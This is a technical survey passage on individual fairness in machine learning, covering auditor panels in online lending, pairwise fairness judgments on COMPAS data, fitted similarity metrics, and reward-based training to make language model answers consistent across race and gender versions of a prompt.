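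The model allows almost anything an auditor might do, so an erratic auditor fits it as well as a thoughtful one, because d can change every round. If the auditor complains about a pair with a gap above α, the distance between those two people could be zero in that round. If the auditor reports no pair, the distances could be so large that every gap in the round is acceptable.

The guarantees depend on the quality of the auditor. The regret bound compares the learner with the best policy that would have satisfied the auditor in every round. If the auditor objects to pairs more or less at random, hardly any policy will meet that standard unless it treats everyone nearly alike. Low regret then means only that the learner is about as accurate as a nearly constant predictor. If the auditor misses violations, the learner can't correct them, because it responds only to complaints. With an auditor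 who never complains, any system would have a record free of violations. Prejudiced auditors would likewise pass their prejudices on to the system.

Missing violations may be a practical problem even for a careful auditor. The 2020 talk on Bechavod and colleagues' work presents the auditor's task as easy, because it involves no numerical questions and one violation per round is enough. Reporting one violation is easier than listing them all, but to report that there are none, the auditor has to check every pair in the round, which means 45 pairs for ten people and 4,950 for a hundred. The auditor also still needs some sense of quantity to judge whether each gap exceeds the tolerance.

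The paper contains theorems and no experiments, so it doesn't show whether auditors would notice unfair pairs in a batch, whether they would complain about the same pairs a week later, or how accurate the resulting system would be. The bounds cover the worst possible sequence of people and complaints, so a real system might have far fewer violations than the table's bounds. An experiment with a few dozen auditors and a standard lending data set would be more informative about how the method works in practice than a better constant in the bounds.

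The NIPS reviewer's request for a realistic example also still applies. Bechavod describes a government lender that periodically hires panels of financial experts and ethicists to report unfair assessments. This is plausible, but the algorithm uses feedback in every round, and periodic panels would provide none in most rounds. Maity wrote in 2026 that the usual practice is to run a neighbour-based check on finished predictions, which needs the distance that the auditor was meant to replace.

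## Panels of auditors and decisions whose outcomes are only partly seen

A bank using the method of Bechavod and colleagues would have to choose one auditor from people who disagree about which applicants are alike, and it would need to know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Bechavod and Roth replace the auditor with a panel and require outcomes only for the applicants the bank accepts. Bechavod later allowed a wider range of voting rules and proved faster rates. Both papers keep the basic protocol, in which a group of people arrives in each round and a complaint about a pair adds a penalty to the learner's loss.

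### How a panel reports a violation

Each member of the panel judges pairs of people by their own implicit distance. The panel reports a pair if at least a fraction γ of its members object to the gap between their scores. In a panel of m members, one objection is enough when γ is 1/m, and everyone must object when γ is 1.

For lending, Bechavod and Roth imagine a panel of ethicists and financial experts who know the history of redlining. They want members from diverse backgrounds to reduce the effect of any one person's implicit biases. They also want the membership to change over time, so that the same few people don't hold power for long or have to review too many decisions.

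Voting makes each auditor's task harder than it is in the single-auditor model. Suppose three auditors, Ada, Ben and Cleo, decide by majority. Ada objects to pairs 1 and 2, Ben to pairs 2 and 3, and Cleo to pairs 3 and 1, so every pair has two objections. If Ada names only pair 1, Ben only pair 2 and Cleo only pair 3, no pair gets a majority and the panel reports nothing. Bechavod compares this to Condorcet's paradox and concludes that members generally have to list every pair they object to. Only a member whose objection is enough by itself for the panel to report a pair can stop after naming one.

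### Why a panel acts like one auditor on each pair

Suppose Ada puts two applicants 0.05 apart, Ben puts them 0.2 apart and Cleo puts them 0.5 apart. The system's scores for them differ by 0.3, and the tolerance is zero. Ada and Ben object, so under majority rule the panel reports the pair. For this pair, the panel's verdict always matches Ben's, because a second auditor objects exactly when the gap in scores exceeds his distance of 0.2.

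This is because the auditors object to a given pair in a fixed order as the gap grows. Only four of the eight combinations of three votes can therefore occur: nobody objects, only Ada does, Ada and Ben do, or all three do.

Bechavod proves that the same holds for every monotone voting rule, meaning one in which an extra objection never cancels a complaint. Formally, let v list the members' votes on a pair, with 1 for an objection and 0 otherwise, and let f(v) be the panel's verdict. The rule is monotone if f(v) ≤ f(v′) whenever v′ contains all the objections in v. Majority rule is monotone, but a rule that reports a pair only when exactly one member objects is not, because a second objection would withdraw the complaint.

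For any monotone rule, panel and pair, there is a pivotal auditor whose verdict matches the panel's under every policy and every tolerance. To find the pivotal distance, list the groups of members whose objections would be enough for a complaint. Take the largest distance within each group, then the smallest of these. (If a rule always or never reports a pair, an imaginary auditor with distance 0 or 1 fills the role.)

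| Rule for reporting the pair | Pivotal distance |
|---|---|
| Any one member objects | 0.05 |
| A majority objects | 0.2 |
| Everyone objects | 0.5 |
| Cleo objects, or Ada and Ben both do | 0.2 |
| Ada and Cleo both object | 0.5 |

The pivotal auditor can differ from pair to pair but doesn't depend on the policy, so the proof for a single auditor still holds with the pivotal distance in place of d. The learner doesn't need to identify the pivotal auditor.

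### Who is overruled

The voting threshold determines whose judgment the system can ignore. The strictest auditor on each pair prevails if one objection is enough, and the most lenient prevails if every auditor must object. Suppose one auditor knows that a career break for childcare is a poor guide to repayment, and therefore considers two applicants similar when everyone else considers them very different. Majority rule would discard that knowledge, even though a diverse panel is meant to contribute it.

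Shah's survey of acceptable gaps in risk scores suggests how much the voting threshold matters. A panel that voted like the Black respondents would report gaps above about 0.02 if a complaint required a quarter of the votes, and above about 0.10 if it required three quarters. For a panel that voted like the White respondents, the limits would be 0.035 and 0.178. Raising the threshold from a quarter to three quarters therefore increases the permitted gap about fivefold, whereas switching panels at either threshold changes it less than twofold.

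No threshold protects against every kind of prejudice. An auditor who thinks that Black and White applicants with the same record are very different will accept any gap between their scores. Under a unanimity rule, that auditor could block every complaint about such pairs, but if one objection were enough, the other auditors could still object. Another auditor might think that a strong Black applicant is no better than a mediocre White one, and object when the system scores the strong applicant higher. If one objection were enough, this auditor could make the system narrow a justified gap.

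A majority's distances can violate the triangle inequality even when each auditor's distances satisfy it, as in the following original example with applicants X, Y and Z.

| Pair | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Y and Z | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| X and Z | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

With zero tolerance, the two small majority distances limit the gap between X and Z to 0.10. Ada and Ben would both accept a gap of 0.6, so Cleo's view prevails over theirs on this pair.

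Rotating the panel weakens majority rule further. Suppose 30% of potential auditors object to a gap between two common types of applicant, and each round draws a new random panel of five. About 16% of panels will have a majority against the gap. The learner has to shrink the share of rounds with violations toward zero, so it must eventually narrow the gap, even though 70% of auditors find it acceptable. With panels of 25, the share of objecting panels falls below 2% but isn't zero.

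Bechavod and Roth argue that a designer can use the same feedback to explore different trade-offs between fairness and accuracy, because the auditors' task is the same for every threshold γ. This seems too optimistic for a system that is already running, since the existing feedback covers only the policies the learner used. With a different γ, the learner would soon have chosen other policies, which no auditor has judged.

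### Learning only from the people accepted

A bank that refuses a creditworthy applicant never discovers its mistake. Learning theorists call this problem "apple tasting", since one finds out whether an apple is good only by biting it. Bechavod and Roth still count the hidden mistakes in the learner's regret. They also warn that data from past decisions may cover only people whom an earlier policy accepted, so a system trained on that data risks repeating the policy's biases. The panel can still object to the treatment of someone the bank refused, because it sees everyone's scores.

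Bechavod and Roth replace the usual count of mistakes with a loss that gives every refusal the same value, so that learning doesn't require the missing outcomes.

| Decision | Loss if the person would repay | Loss if the person would default |
|---|---|---|
| Accept, ordinary loss | 0 | 1 |
| Refuse, ordinary loss | 1 | 0 |
| Accept, substitute loss | 0 | 1 |
| Refuse, substitute loss | 1/2 | 1/2 |

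For someone who would repay, accepting gives a lower loss than refusing, by 1 under the ordinary loss and by 1/2 under the substitute. For someone who would default, accepting gives a higher loss by the same amounts. The substitute therefore halves every difference in loss between two policies, so the policy with the fewest mistakes still has the lowest loss.

The learner still has to estimate what accepting a refused person would have cost. It usually does this by giving more weight to outcomes it was unlikely to see. If a policy accepts someone with probability 0.1 and the person defaults, the learner counts the default ten times, to make up for the nine times in ten when it would have seen nothing. These estimates are right on average but noisy, which slows learning. They also require the bank to lend occasionally to people it expects to default, because it learns nothing about a type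 of applicant it never accepts.

### The rates for a million rounds

The rates of √T for regret and T^(3/4) for violations, mentioned earlier, come from Bechavod's March 2024 preprint and assume that the learner sees all outcomes. When the learner sees outcomes only for accepted people, the preprint's rates are T^(2/3) for regret and T^(5/6) for violations. The version published at a conference that July has weaker regret bounds, equal to the bounds on violations. The table shows the powers of T for a million rounds, ignoring constants, and includes the earlier results for algorithms that can handle large sets of rules.

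| Result | Outcomes seen | Regret | Rounds with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bechavod and colleagues | All | 46,400 | 46,400 |
| Bechavod, preprint | All | 1,000 | 31,600 |
| Bechavod, published | All | 31,600 | 31,600 |
| Bechavod and Roth | Accepted only | 293,000 | 293,000 |
| Bechavod, preprint | Accepted only | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Bechavod, published | Accepted only | 100,000 | 100,000 |

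The published paper gives no reason for the change. It may be due to a gap in the preprint's algorithm, which adjusts the weight on complaints using the policy's exact probabilities, although the learner can only estimate them. The gap may be fixable, but the published rates are safer to rely on. They use a fixed weight that depends on the planned number of rounds.

The preprint also describes how a designer can accept more mistakes in return for fewer violations. With all outcomes visible, regret grows as T^(1/2 + 2b) and violations as T^(3/4 − b), for any b from 0 to 1/4. For a million rounds, b = 0 gives the 1,000 and 31,600 in the table, and b = 1/12 gives 10,000 of each. At b = 1/4, violations fall to 1,000 but regret rises to a million. That setting is useless, since a constant predictor also has regret of at most order T and never violates fairness.

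With outcomes only for accepted people, the frontier is T^(2/3 + 2b) and T^(5/6 − b), for b up to 1/6. The two are equal at T^(7/9), or 46,400 for a million rounds, the same as the earlier result with all outcomes visible. Moving along either frontier means dividing the weight on mistakes by T^(2b). (The preprint says to multiply, which would have the opposite effect.)

The omitted constants are large. With all outcomes visible, the published bound on violations is proportional to

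(1/ε) · s^(3/4) · k^(3/4) · T^(3/4) · √(ln|H|),

where s is the size of a set of people on which any two rules in H disagree at least once. A thousand rules need s to be at least 10. With s = 10, k = 2 and ε = 0.1, the factors other than T^(3/4) multiply to about 249. Even if the unstated constant is 1, the bound guarantees nothing until almost four billion rounds.

Bechavod leaves open how many violations are unavoidable for a learner whose regret grows more slowly than T. Such a learner has to take some risks because it starts without information about the outcomes or the auditors' distances.

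### Fewer optimisation calls

The algorithms for large sets of rules do not explicitly list the policy's probabilities. Each optimisation call solves one classification problem and returns one randomly drawn rule. A panel cannot judge the policy from a single draw. Suppose a policy chooses at random between a rule that approves only the first of two applicants and a rule that approves only the second. Each applicant has an equal 50% chance of approval, but an auditor who saw either rule alone would see a gap of 1 between them.

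The learner therefore has to draw many rules and show the panel their average. The earlier method for fully visible outcomes used T draws in every round. Bechavod observes that the average only has to be accurate for the k people present, and uses 64 ln(2kT/δ)/ε² draws, where δ is the permitted chance of failure. The panel applies a stricter tolerance, α − ε/2, so that sampling error can't make it miss a real violation.

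For a million rounds with k = 2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this means about 116,000 calls per round instead of a million. With ε = 0.01, it means 11.6 million, more than the old method used. At that ε, the new method saves calls only in runs longer than about 13 million rounds.

When outcomes are seen only for accepted people, estimating the missing losses takes further calls, which bring the total at ε = 0.1 to about 119,000. Bechavod and Roth state their theorem with T draws per round, but their proof uses T^(38/45), or about 117,000, so there may be no saving at this scale.

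### Later work

Neither paper reports an experiment, and there appears to be no direct extension or empirical test of auditor panels from 2025 or 2026. In the closest recent studies, such as Shah's, researchers ask people about similarity itself. Olson and colleagues learn a Mahalanobis distance from people's comparisons within groups of three. It is still unknown how often real panels would reach a majority, or how accurate a lender could remain while satisfying them.

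## Collecting judgments about pairs before training

Jung and colleagues collect people's judgments once, before training, whereas the auditors in the online models have to keep reviewing decisions for as long as the system learns. They show people pairs of individuals, ask how a fair system would treat each pair, and look for the most accurate classifier that is consistent with the answers. The first version of their work, *Eliciting and Enforcing Subjective Individual Fairness* (2019), does not assume that the answers fit any metric.

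### From answers to constraints

For two individuals A and B, a person picks one of four answers:

- a fair system must treat A and B the same;
- it must treat A at least as well as B;
- it must treat B at least as well as A;
- it may treat them differently, without restriction.

The one-sided answers go beyond the condition of Dwork and colleagues, which uses a symmetric distance and so must limit the gap in treatment between two people equally in both directions.

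Every answer except the last one limits the classifier's probabilities. Write p(x) for the probability that x gets a favourable prediction. If someone thinks that x′ should do at least as well as x, the constraint is

p(x) − p(x′) ≤ t + e(x, x′),

where t is a tolerance that applies to all pairs and e(x, x′) is the excess beyond it. The answer "the same" produces this constraint in both directions. The designer also sets a budget b for the average excess, weighting each excess by the share of people who wanted that constraint. For the applicants with approval probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, a tolerance of 0.05 leaves an excess of 0.15. If 60% of the people asked want equal treatment, the pair adds 0.09 to the total before averaging.

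The problem is still solvable when people contradict each other or themselves, because a constant predictor satisfies every constraint, but contradictions reduce accuracy. Suppose one person wants A to do at least as well as B, another wants B to do at least as well as C, and a third wants C to do at least as well as A. With no tolerance and no budget, all three must get the same probability. With a positive budget, the learner can break some constraints, and breaking one uses less of the budget when fewer people wanted it.

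### A game over penalties

Jung and colleagues solve this problem as a repeated game between a learner and an opponent who sets penalties. A round goes as follows:

1. The opponent puts a penalty on each constraint, subject to a cap on the total.
2. The learner picks the classifier with the lowest sum of error rate and penalties.
3. The opponent shifts penalties towards the constraints that this classifier breaks.

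After the last round, the final policy picks one of the learner's classifiers at random for each decision.

The learner's step is an ordinary classification problem with adjusted losses. Suppose there are 1,000 people, so each mistake adds 0.001 to the error rate. Applicant x would repay and x′ would default, but people want x′ to be treated at least as well as x. While the penalty is below 0.001, the learner approves only x, because a mistake would add more to its loss than the penalty would. Above 0.001, it approves both or neither. The opponent then lowers the penalty and the learner switches back. Averaged over many rounds, the gap between the two approval probabilities settles near the tolerance.

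The method provably approaches the best trade-off, but the guarantee requires many rounds. For the 5,829 COMPAS records in the study, the formula requires about 200 million rounds to bring the error rate within 2 percentage points of the best possible and the constraints within 0.05 of their limits. In practice, about 1,000 rounds were enough, but the learner's step in those runs used a heuristic, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

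### What carries over to new people

A bank needs its classifier to respect people's views about applicants whom nobody has judged. Jung and colleagues measure the violation for each pair as the gap beyond the tolerance, or zero if there is none, multiplied by the share of people who want the constraint. They prove that, with enough data, the average violation in the sample is close to the average over pairs drawn at random from the population. This average can be low even when violations are severe for an uncommon kind of pair.

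The theorem assumes a limit on the classifier's flexibility, because a very flexible classifier could equalise its predictions for the judged pairs without treating other similar people similarly. The limit is on the VC dimension, the largest number of people whom the available rules can label in every possible combination. Linear rules with nine features have a VC dimension of 10. For these rules and a permitted discrepancy of 0.1, the theorem's bound on the chance of failure falls below 1 only with about 6.5 billion people and 170 million judged pairs. The theorem shows that fairness carries over beyond the judged pairs with enough data, but its bound is uninformative for a study with a few thousand answers.

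### Forty-three students and the COMPAS data

The study recruited 43 undergraduates. Each saw 50 random pairs of COMPAS defendants and said whether a system should treat the two equally. The students could see the defendants' sex, age, race and criminal record, but not whether they had reoffended. Their answers produced 1,432 constraints, an average of 33 per student. If each constraint corresponds to one pair, the students wanted equal treatment for two thirds of the pairs they saw.

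Jung and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each student's answers, allowing no excess over the tolerance, which they varied from 0 to 1. Without constraints, the error rate was 32%. Some students' constraints allowed large reductions in unfairness for a small increase in error, while others produced the worst trade-off possible. At a tolerance of 0.3, error rates differed by nearly 8 percentage points among classifiers for students who had chosen about 16 constraints.

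The paper compares this spread with an 18-point range, from 32% to a worst case of 50%, which makes the disagreement look smaller than it is. About 46% of the defendants reoffended, so predicting that nobody will reoffend has an error rate of 46% and satisfies every constraint. A policy that follows the best classifier 30% of the time and this constant rule otherwise never creates a gap above 0.3 between two defendants. Its error rate is 0.3 × 32% + 0.7 × 46% = 41.8%. At this tolerance, no set of answers should raise the error rate by more than about 10 points, and the error rates for students with the same number of constraints differed by most of that amount. The reported worst case of 50% also suggests that the heuristic sometimes failed to find the constant rule.

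Constraints on 16 pairs can have a large effect on error, even though they involve at most 32 of the 5,829 defendants. The study used linear rules with a handful of features, so equalising two defendants changes the predictions for many others. A very flexible classifier could satisfy the constraints by changing its predictions only for the paired defendants and anyone with an identical record. The measured error therefore depends on the type of classifier as well as on the students' judgments. This may also explain why the error rate correlated more strongly with a student's total number of constraints (0.69) than with the number linking defendants who had different outcomes (0.489), although only the latter force a classifier to make mistakes.

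Jung and colleagues also combined all the students' constraints, with zero tolerance and a varying budget. The classifier regained its full accuracy once the average violation was about 25%, so they conclude that roughly a quarter of the constraints caused all the difficulty. In other words, the most accurate classifier already gave equal treatment in about three quarters of the cases where students wanted it. All these results are for the training data. The students were not people COMPAS affects, and the paper warns against using their answers to change the tool.

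### Fairness graphs

*Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2019) uses similar judgments to change the data instead of constraining the classifier. Its "fairness graph" links pairs of people who are equally deserving for the task. Judges can link pairs directly or sort people into classes, such as star ratings, and link everyone within a class. If two groups are hard to compare, judges can rank each group separately and link people at the same level. For example, researchers in programming languages tend to have fewer citations than those in machine learning, so a recruiter could link the top tenth of one field with the top tenth of the other.

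The method then computes a shorter list of features z = Vᵀx for each person, choosing the matrix V to minimise

(1 − β) Σ Wˣᵢⱼ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² + β Σ Wᶠᵢⱼ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖².

The weight Wᶠ is 1 for linked pairs and 0 for others, so the second sum pulls equally deserving people together. Wˣ is positive only for near neighbours in the original data, so the first sum preserves some of the original structure. β sets the balance between the two sums. A further condition on V prevents it from giving everyone the same features. Any standard classifier can then use the new features, and V can be applied to new applicants without collecting judgments about them.

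Nobody has to write down a metric, but the method uses Euclidean distance to find the near neighbours, and its new features define a second metric. The distance between two people's new features is ‖Vᵀ(x − x′)‖, a Mahalanobis distance, which is the form that Gillen and colleagues assumed for their auditor. Olson and colleagues point out this general connection between learning a representation and learning a metric.

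In one test, a classifier predicted which of 1,993 American communities were violent. The graph came from residents' star ratings of safety, which were available for about 1,500 communities. Consistency here measures how closely predictions agree across linked pairs. It reached 68%, while no competing method improved on the baseline. With only 10% of the ratings, consistency was 59%. But the classifier became worse at ranking violent communities above non-violent ones, and its predictions for near neighbours in the original data became less consistent.

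For the COMPAS test, Lahoti and colleagues linked defendants using the tool's own risk scores rather than human judgments of pairs. They ranked defendants by score within each racial group and linked those at the same level. They report nearly equal rates of positive predictions for Black defendants and others, but this follows from how they drew the links. If everyone at a given level gets the same prediction, the groups' rates must match, whatever their actual rates of rearrest (55% and 41% in this data). The method was no better at giving linked defendants consistent predictions than other ways of learning a representation.

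### Recovering a metric from answers

A metric fitted to people's answers gives a distance for every pair, including pairs with people who apply years later. It can also need far fewer numbers than a separate distance for each pair. For example, a Mahalanobis distance on eight features has 36 free parameters, no matter how many people apply. But fitting a metric requires an assumption about how the distances behave.

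Ilvento assumes no formula for the metric. She picks a reference person r and asks an arbiter which of two others is closer to r. Enough of these comparisons rank everyone by distance from r, and the answers to a few numerical questions then convert the ranking into approximate distances. If x is 0.30 from r and y is 0.35 from r, the triangle inequality implies that x and y are at least 0.05 apart. Using this lower limit as the distance is safe, because it can only make the fairness condition stricter. But two people who are both 0.30 from r are treated as identical, even though they could be 0.60 apart. Using several reference people reduces this problem, since the method can use the largest lower limit for each pair.

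Sorting a thousand people takes around 10,000 comparisons per reference person, but the number of numerical questions grows only with the logarithm of the population for a given precision. Extending the distances to new people requires assuming that a program can learn from someone's features whether they are within a given distance of the reference person r. The main results also assume a single consistent arbiter, or several who always agree, though Ilvento gives a version that allows limited errors.

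*Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) gives two methods for fitting a squared Mahalanobis distance to noisy answers. The first, FACE, takes groups of comparable examples, finds the directions in which members of a group differ most, and ignores those directions when measuring distance. The second, EXPLORE, uses pairs labelled comparable or not. It assumes that a person calls a pair comparable with probability 2/(1 + eᵈ), where d is the squared distance. This probability falls from 1 at d = 0 to 0.54 at d = 1 and 0.09 at d = 3.

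Neither method's experiments used newly collected human judgments. In a test on word meanings, Mukherjee and colleagues treated 1,200 popular baby names as comparable. Each method then removed five of seven unwanted associations, such as the one between European-American names and pleasant words. For income prediction, they treated a man and a woman as comparable if both earned more than $50,000 or both earned less. Lahoti and colleagues object to using recorded outcomes as the standard of similarity in this way, because the outcomes may themselves reflect unfairness.

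Olson and colleagues use only answers to questions like "is i more similar to j or to k?" and allow some answers to be wrong. In their model, if the squared distances from i to j and k are 1 and 3, the person answers correctly 88% of the time. Their algorithm computes a rough estimate of the Mahalanobis matrix and refines it by gradient descent. After T steps with n people, the error is at most a constant times e⁻ᵀ + 1/n.

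They call such questions reasonable to ask in practice, but the number required is a serious obstacle. Their synthetic tests had 120 people and used about half of all possible triplets, or roughly 840,000 answers. At ten seconds each, that is more than a year of full-time work. The answers were simulated from a random Mahalanobis metric, so the tests show that the algorithm works when its assumptions are true. A classifier trained on the estimated metric had almost the same fairness score under the true metric, with differences of 0.6% or less.

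Wang and colleagues tried Mahalanobis metrics on real human ratings, with mixed results. Metrics learned from former jurors' risk ratings were clearly better than Euclidean distance at predicting which defendants the jurors would rate more alike, but only slightly better at predicting the ratings themselves. When they learned a metric from the COMPAS tool's scores instead, the share of wrong comparisons in the broadest test fell from 40% to 38%. That difference is smaller than the variation between runs, although they describe their metrics as better by a large margin.

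Mukherjee and colleagues describe the methods of Gillen and colleagues and of Jung and colleagues as combining metric learning with enforcement. The description fits only the first method, which estimates distances. Jung and colleagues' method produces no distances and accepts answers that no metric could match, which is the main advantage of using raw pairs. The weakness of raw pairs is that people can judge only a small fraction of them. The students judged at most 2,150 of the 17 million possible pairs of defendants.

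### The cost of enforcing a fitted metric

Shah fitted Mahalanobis distances to the majority's answers about COMPAS defendants, then trained classifiers with a penalty on large score gaps. The table compares training with a loose tolerance of 0.10 and with the tighter tolerances that respondents typically accepted (0.039 and 0.063 for the two populations). The last two rows show the loosely trained model with all its scores moved towards 0.5. A violation is a similar pair whose score gap exceeds the tighter tolerance. The Brier loss is the average squared difference between score and outcome, and scoring everyone 0.5 would give 0.25.

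| Method | Accuracy | Violations | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose tolerance | 68.1% | 22.1% | 0.211 |
| Tighter tolerances | 67.2% | 3.4% | 0.218 |
| Loose, gaps cut to a half | 68.1% | 2.0% | 0.224 |
| Loose, gaps cut to a tenth | 68.1% | 0.0% | 0.244 |

Tighter tolerances removed most violations and lowered accuracy by less than one point. But shrinking the scores towards 0.5 removed all violations without changing any decisions at a cut-off of 0.5, so a low violation rate is weak evidence of fair decisions if someone later applies a cut-off. In the method of Jung and colleagues, the system uses the scores as probabilities and decides at random, so moving them towards 0.5 would lower accuracy. Shah also notes that the training data replaced two of the features behind people's answers with COMPAS scores, so the distances in this test no longer directly represent people's judgments.

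### How far people agree

Both approaches work best when people mostly agree. Mukherjee and colleagues assume that in many areas people agree about fairness more than they disagree. Lahoti and colleagues assume high consensus and say their method loses its advantage without it.

The evidence for such a consensus is weak, since agreement in Shah's surveys was moderate at best. Answers to the survey on acceptable gaps may also reflect whether respondents thought the defendants were similar. The pairs were chosen using the fitted metric, and respondents were told that the defendants were already similar by their community's standard. A respondent who disagreed might have accepted or rejected a gap for that reason.

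Judgments about text show the same problem. In *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* (2022), crowdworkers judged which pairs of texts a classifier should treat alike. They disagreed a lot, but a model trained on their answers still helped make a toxicity classifier fairer. The paper suggests that experts and the people affected would disagree less. *Whose Preferences?* (2024) examines how annotators' demographics affect their judgments of the same pairs. It also describes an alternative to majority labels, in which a model predicts each annotator's answer separately and then combines the predictions, so minority views are not lost at the start.

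Other researchers use people's judgments to decide which features should count toward similarity. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) proposes a test for whether a similarity function for defendants should include race. Crowdworkers see pairs of defendants whom the function rates as very similar but who have very different risk scores, and say whether the difference in scores is fair. If they call significantly more of these differences fair when the function includes race, then including race makes the function match their views less well, and the function should leave it out.

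*Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) comes closer to the study that Jung and colleagues left for future work. Social workers and parents used an interactive tool to explore predictions of child maltreatment while researchers interviewed them. Parents can be the subject of such predictions, and social workers have to act on them, so both have more at stake than students judging strangers' criminal records.

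## Matching a language model's answers across demographic versions of a prompt

Finding pairs of similar people and asking others to judge them is slow, but anyone can make a pair of similar prompts in seconds. An auditor can take a white user's question about long-term saving, change "white" to "black", and send both versions to a language model. An attribute-swap comparison also requires a probability distribution over outputs, which the model provides. It writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token.

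If the answer is a plain yes or no, Hu and Rangwala's test applies without changes. Answers of several hundred words are much harder to compare because two of them almost always differ somewhere, even when the same model wrote both for the same prompt. The auditor therefore has to decide which differences matter.

Early work avoided this decision by turning each text into a number. Garg and colleagues (2019) swapped the words that name a group in written comments and penalised any difference between a toxicity classifier's outputs for the original and altered versions. Huang and colleagues (2020) ran a sentiment classifier on a language model's continuations of two versions of a prompt and compared the two distributions of scores by Wasserstein (earthmover) distance. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* that such scores miss subtler biases in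 long texts, such as slightly different recommendations for two equally qualified candidates.

### What has to match

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) try to train a model to give matching free-text answers across demographic versions of a prompt. Most of them did the work at Meta.

Write x and x′ for two versions of a prompt that differ only in the race or gender they mention. Let Y be the model's answer, and let H(Y) be the parts of it that matter: its conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. The model is counterfactually invariant if, for every possible value h,

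P(H(Y) = h | x) ≈ P(H(Y) = h | x′).

Without H, this would be Hu and Rangwala's condition applied to whole texts, and two answers that differed only in saying "she" or "he" would count as different. Demir and colleagues introduce their definition through Kusner and colleagues' causal one, but they swap only the demographic attribute and hold the rest of the prompt fixed.

For loan decisions, the output divergence could be chosen from a few known formulas, but specifying H for text requires someone to judge what makes two pieces of advice equivalent. Demir and colleagues accept that H has no general formula. In training, they replace it with the score from a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to rate each answer's quality with a single number.

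### Why ordinary training widens the gap

Developers already use reward models to make language models more helpful. The method here is GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the language model writes 16 answers to each prompt and the reward model scores them. The update then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. It compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt, so the process never compares the answers to x with the answers to x′.

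This would matter less if the reward model ignored race and gender. To check whether it did, Demir and colleagues scored the same answers under both versions of a prompt, using only answers with none of the race or gender words on their list. The table shows how much higher the average score was under the white or male version.

| Comparison | All answers | Answers written for white or male prompts | Answers written for Black or female prompts |
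|---|---|---|---|
| White minus Black | 0.243 | 0.331 | 0.153 |
| Male minus female | 0.236 | 0.379 | 0.088 |

The same answer scored higher under the white version of the prompt in 69% of comparisons and under the male version in 74%. The general advantage of about 0.24 can't affect GRPO, because it raises every answer to a prompt equally. The gap between the last two columns can affect it, because an answer written for a white user gains more from the white prompt than an answer written for a Black user does. Half of that gap, about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender, is in effect a bonus for fitting the answer to the group named in the prompt, and ordinary training will reinforce whatever increases that bonus.

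### Four training objectives

Response Matching, the most direct of the four objectives that Demir and colleagues tried, adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ × (average over positions t of D_JS(q_t, q′_t)).

Here q_t and q′_t are the model's next-token distributions under x and x′ after the same opening words, D_JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and λ is 0.1. The training program differentiates the divergence itself, so the penalty doesn't cancel out as it does in the printed bandit update. But the penalty applies even to harmless differences such as pronouns, so the other three objectives compare rewards instead of words.

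Reward Symmetrization scores each answer under both versions of the prompt and trains the model on the average score. Before the second scoring, fixed rules rewrite the answer for the other group, swapping "she" and "he" or "black" and "white" but leaving phrases like "Black Friday" unchanged. The weakness is that a high average doesn't require equal scores. An answer that scores 10 and 2 averages 6, which beats one that scores 5 on both.

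Reward Expectation Matching penalises unequal averages. If μ and μ′ are the average rewards of the answers to x and x′, the penalty is ½(μ − μ′)². In practice, this adds a correction to each answer's reward. For an answer to x, the correction is

−α × (estimated gap μ − μ′) × (this answer's reward − average reward of the other answers to x),

with α set to 0.1. Suppose the answers to the male version average 5 and those to the female version average 3. A male-version answer that scores one point above the others loses 0.2, and a female-version answer that scores one point above the others gains 0.2. The correction closes the gap partly by making the better answers worse, although the ordinary reward still pushes both sets up.

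Rewards for different prompts have no common scale. A reward model's training depends only on differences between answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for one prompt would fit people's choices equally well. The advantage of about 0.24 for white and male prompts may be partly such a constant. Reward Expectation Matching would treat it as a real difference in quality and remove it by making the answers to those prompts worse.

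Transformed Reward Expectation Matching avoids this by making every comparison under a single prompt. Let y be an answer to x and y′ an answer to x′, let r be the reward, and let τ be the rewriting rules. The penalty is

½(E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½(E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])².

If x mentions a woman and x′ a man, the first term compares how well two sets of answers score under the woman's prompt: those written for her, and those written for the man and then rewritten for a woman. The second term does the reverse. Suppose the two original sets of answers are equally good, but the reward model adds 0.24 to every score under the man's prompt. The plain version has a gap of 0.24 to close. In the transformed version, the 0.24 appears in both averages under the man's prompt and cancels.

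The rewriting also exposes some kinds of tailoring. If the answers to a Black user recommend "Black-owned" banks, the rules change this to "White-owned" banks for the white user. A reward model would probably give that a low score, and the resulting gap in scores would discourage the original recommendation.

Still, equal average rewards are a much weaker condition than matching answers. If the model recommended savings accounts to women and shares to men, and the reward model rated both recommendations equally, the penalty could be zero. It could also be zero if half the answers to one version were excellent and half poor, while all the answers to the other were mediocre. Demir and colleagues assume that answers with the same substance get the same rewards. Their objective relies on the converse, that equal rewards indicate the same substance, which is false in general.

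### What the training did

Demir and colleagues started with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model with four billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it on 10,000 prompts from conversations that never mention a person, to minimize its demographic bias. They then ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, once with ordinary GRPO and once with each of the four objectives. The prompts came from a set of 2,582 pairs, 1,636 of which compare black with white and 946 female with male. For the main runs they used only the 1,737 pairs that should get equal answers under their labelling policy, and they always tested on held-out pairs.

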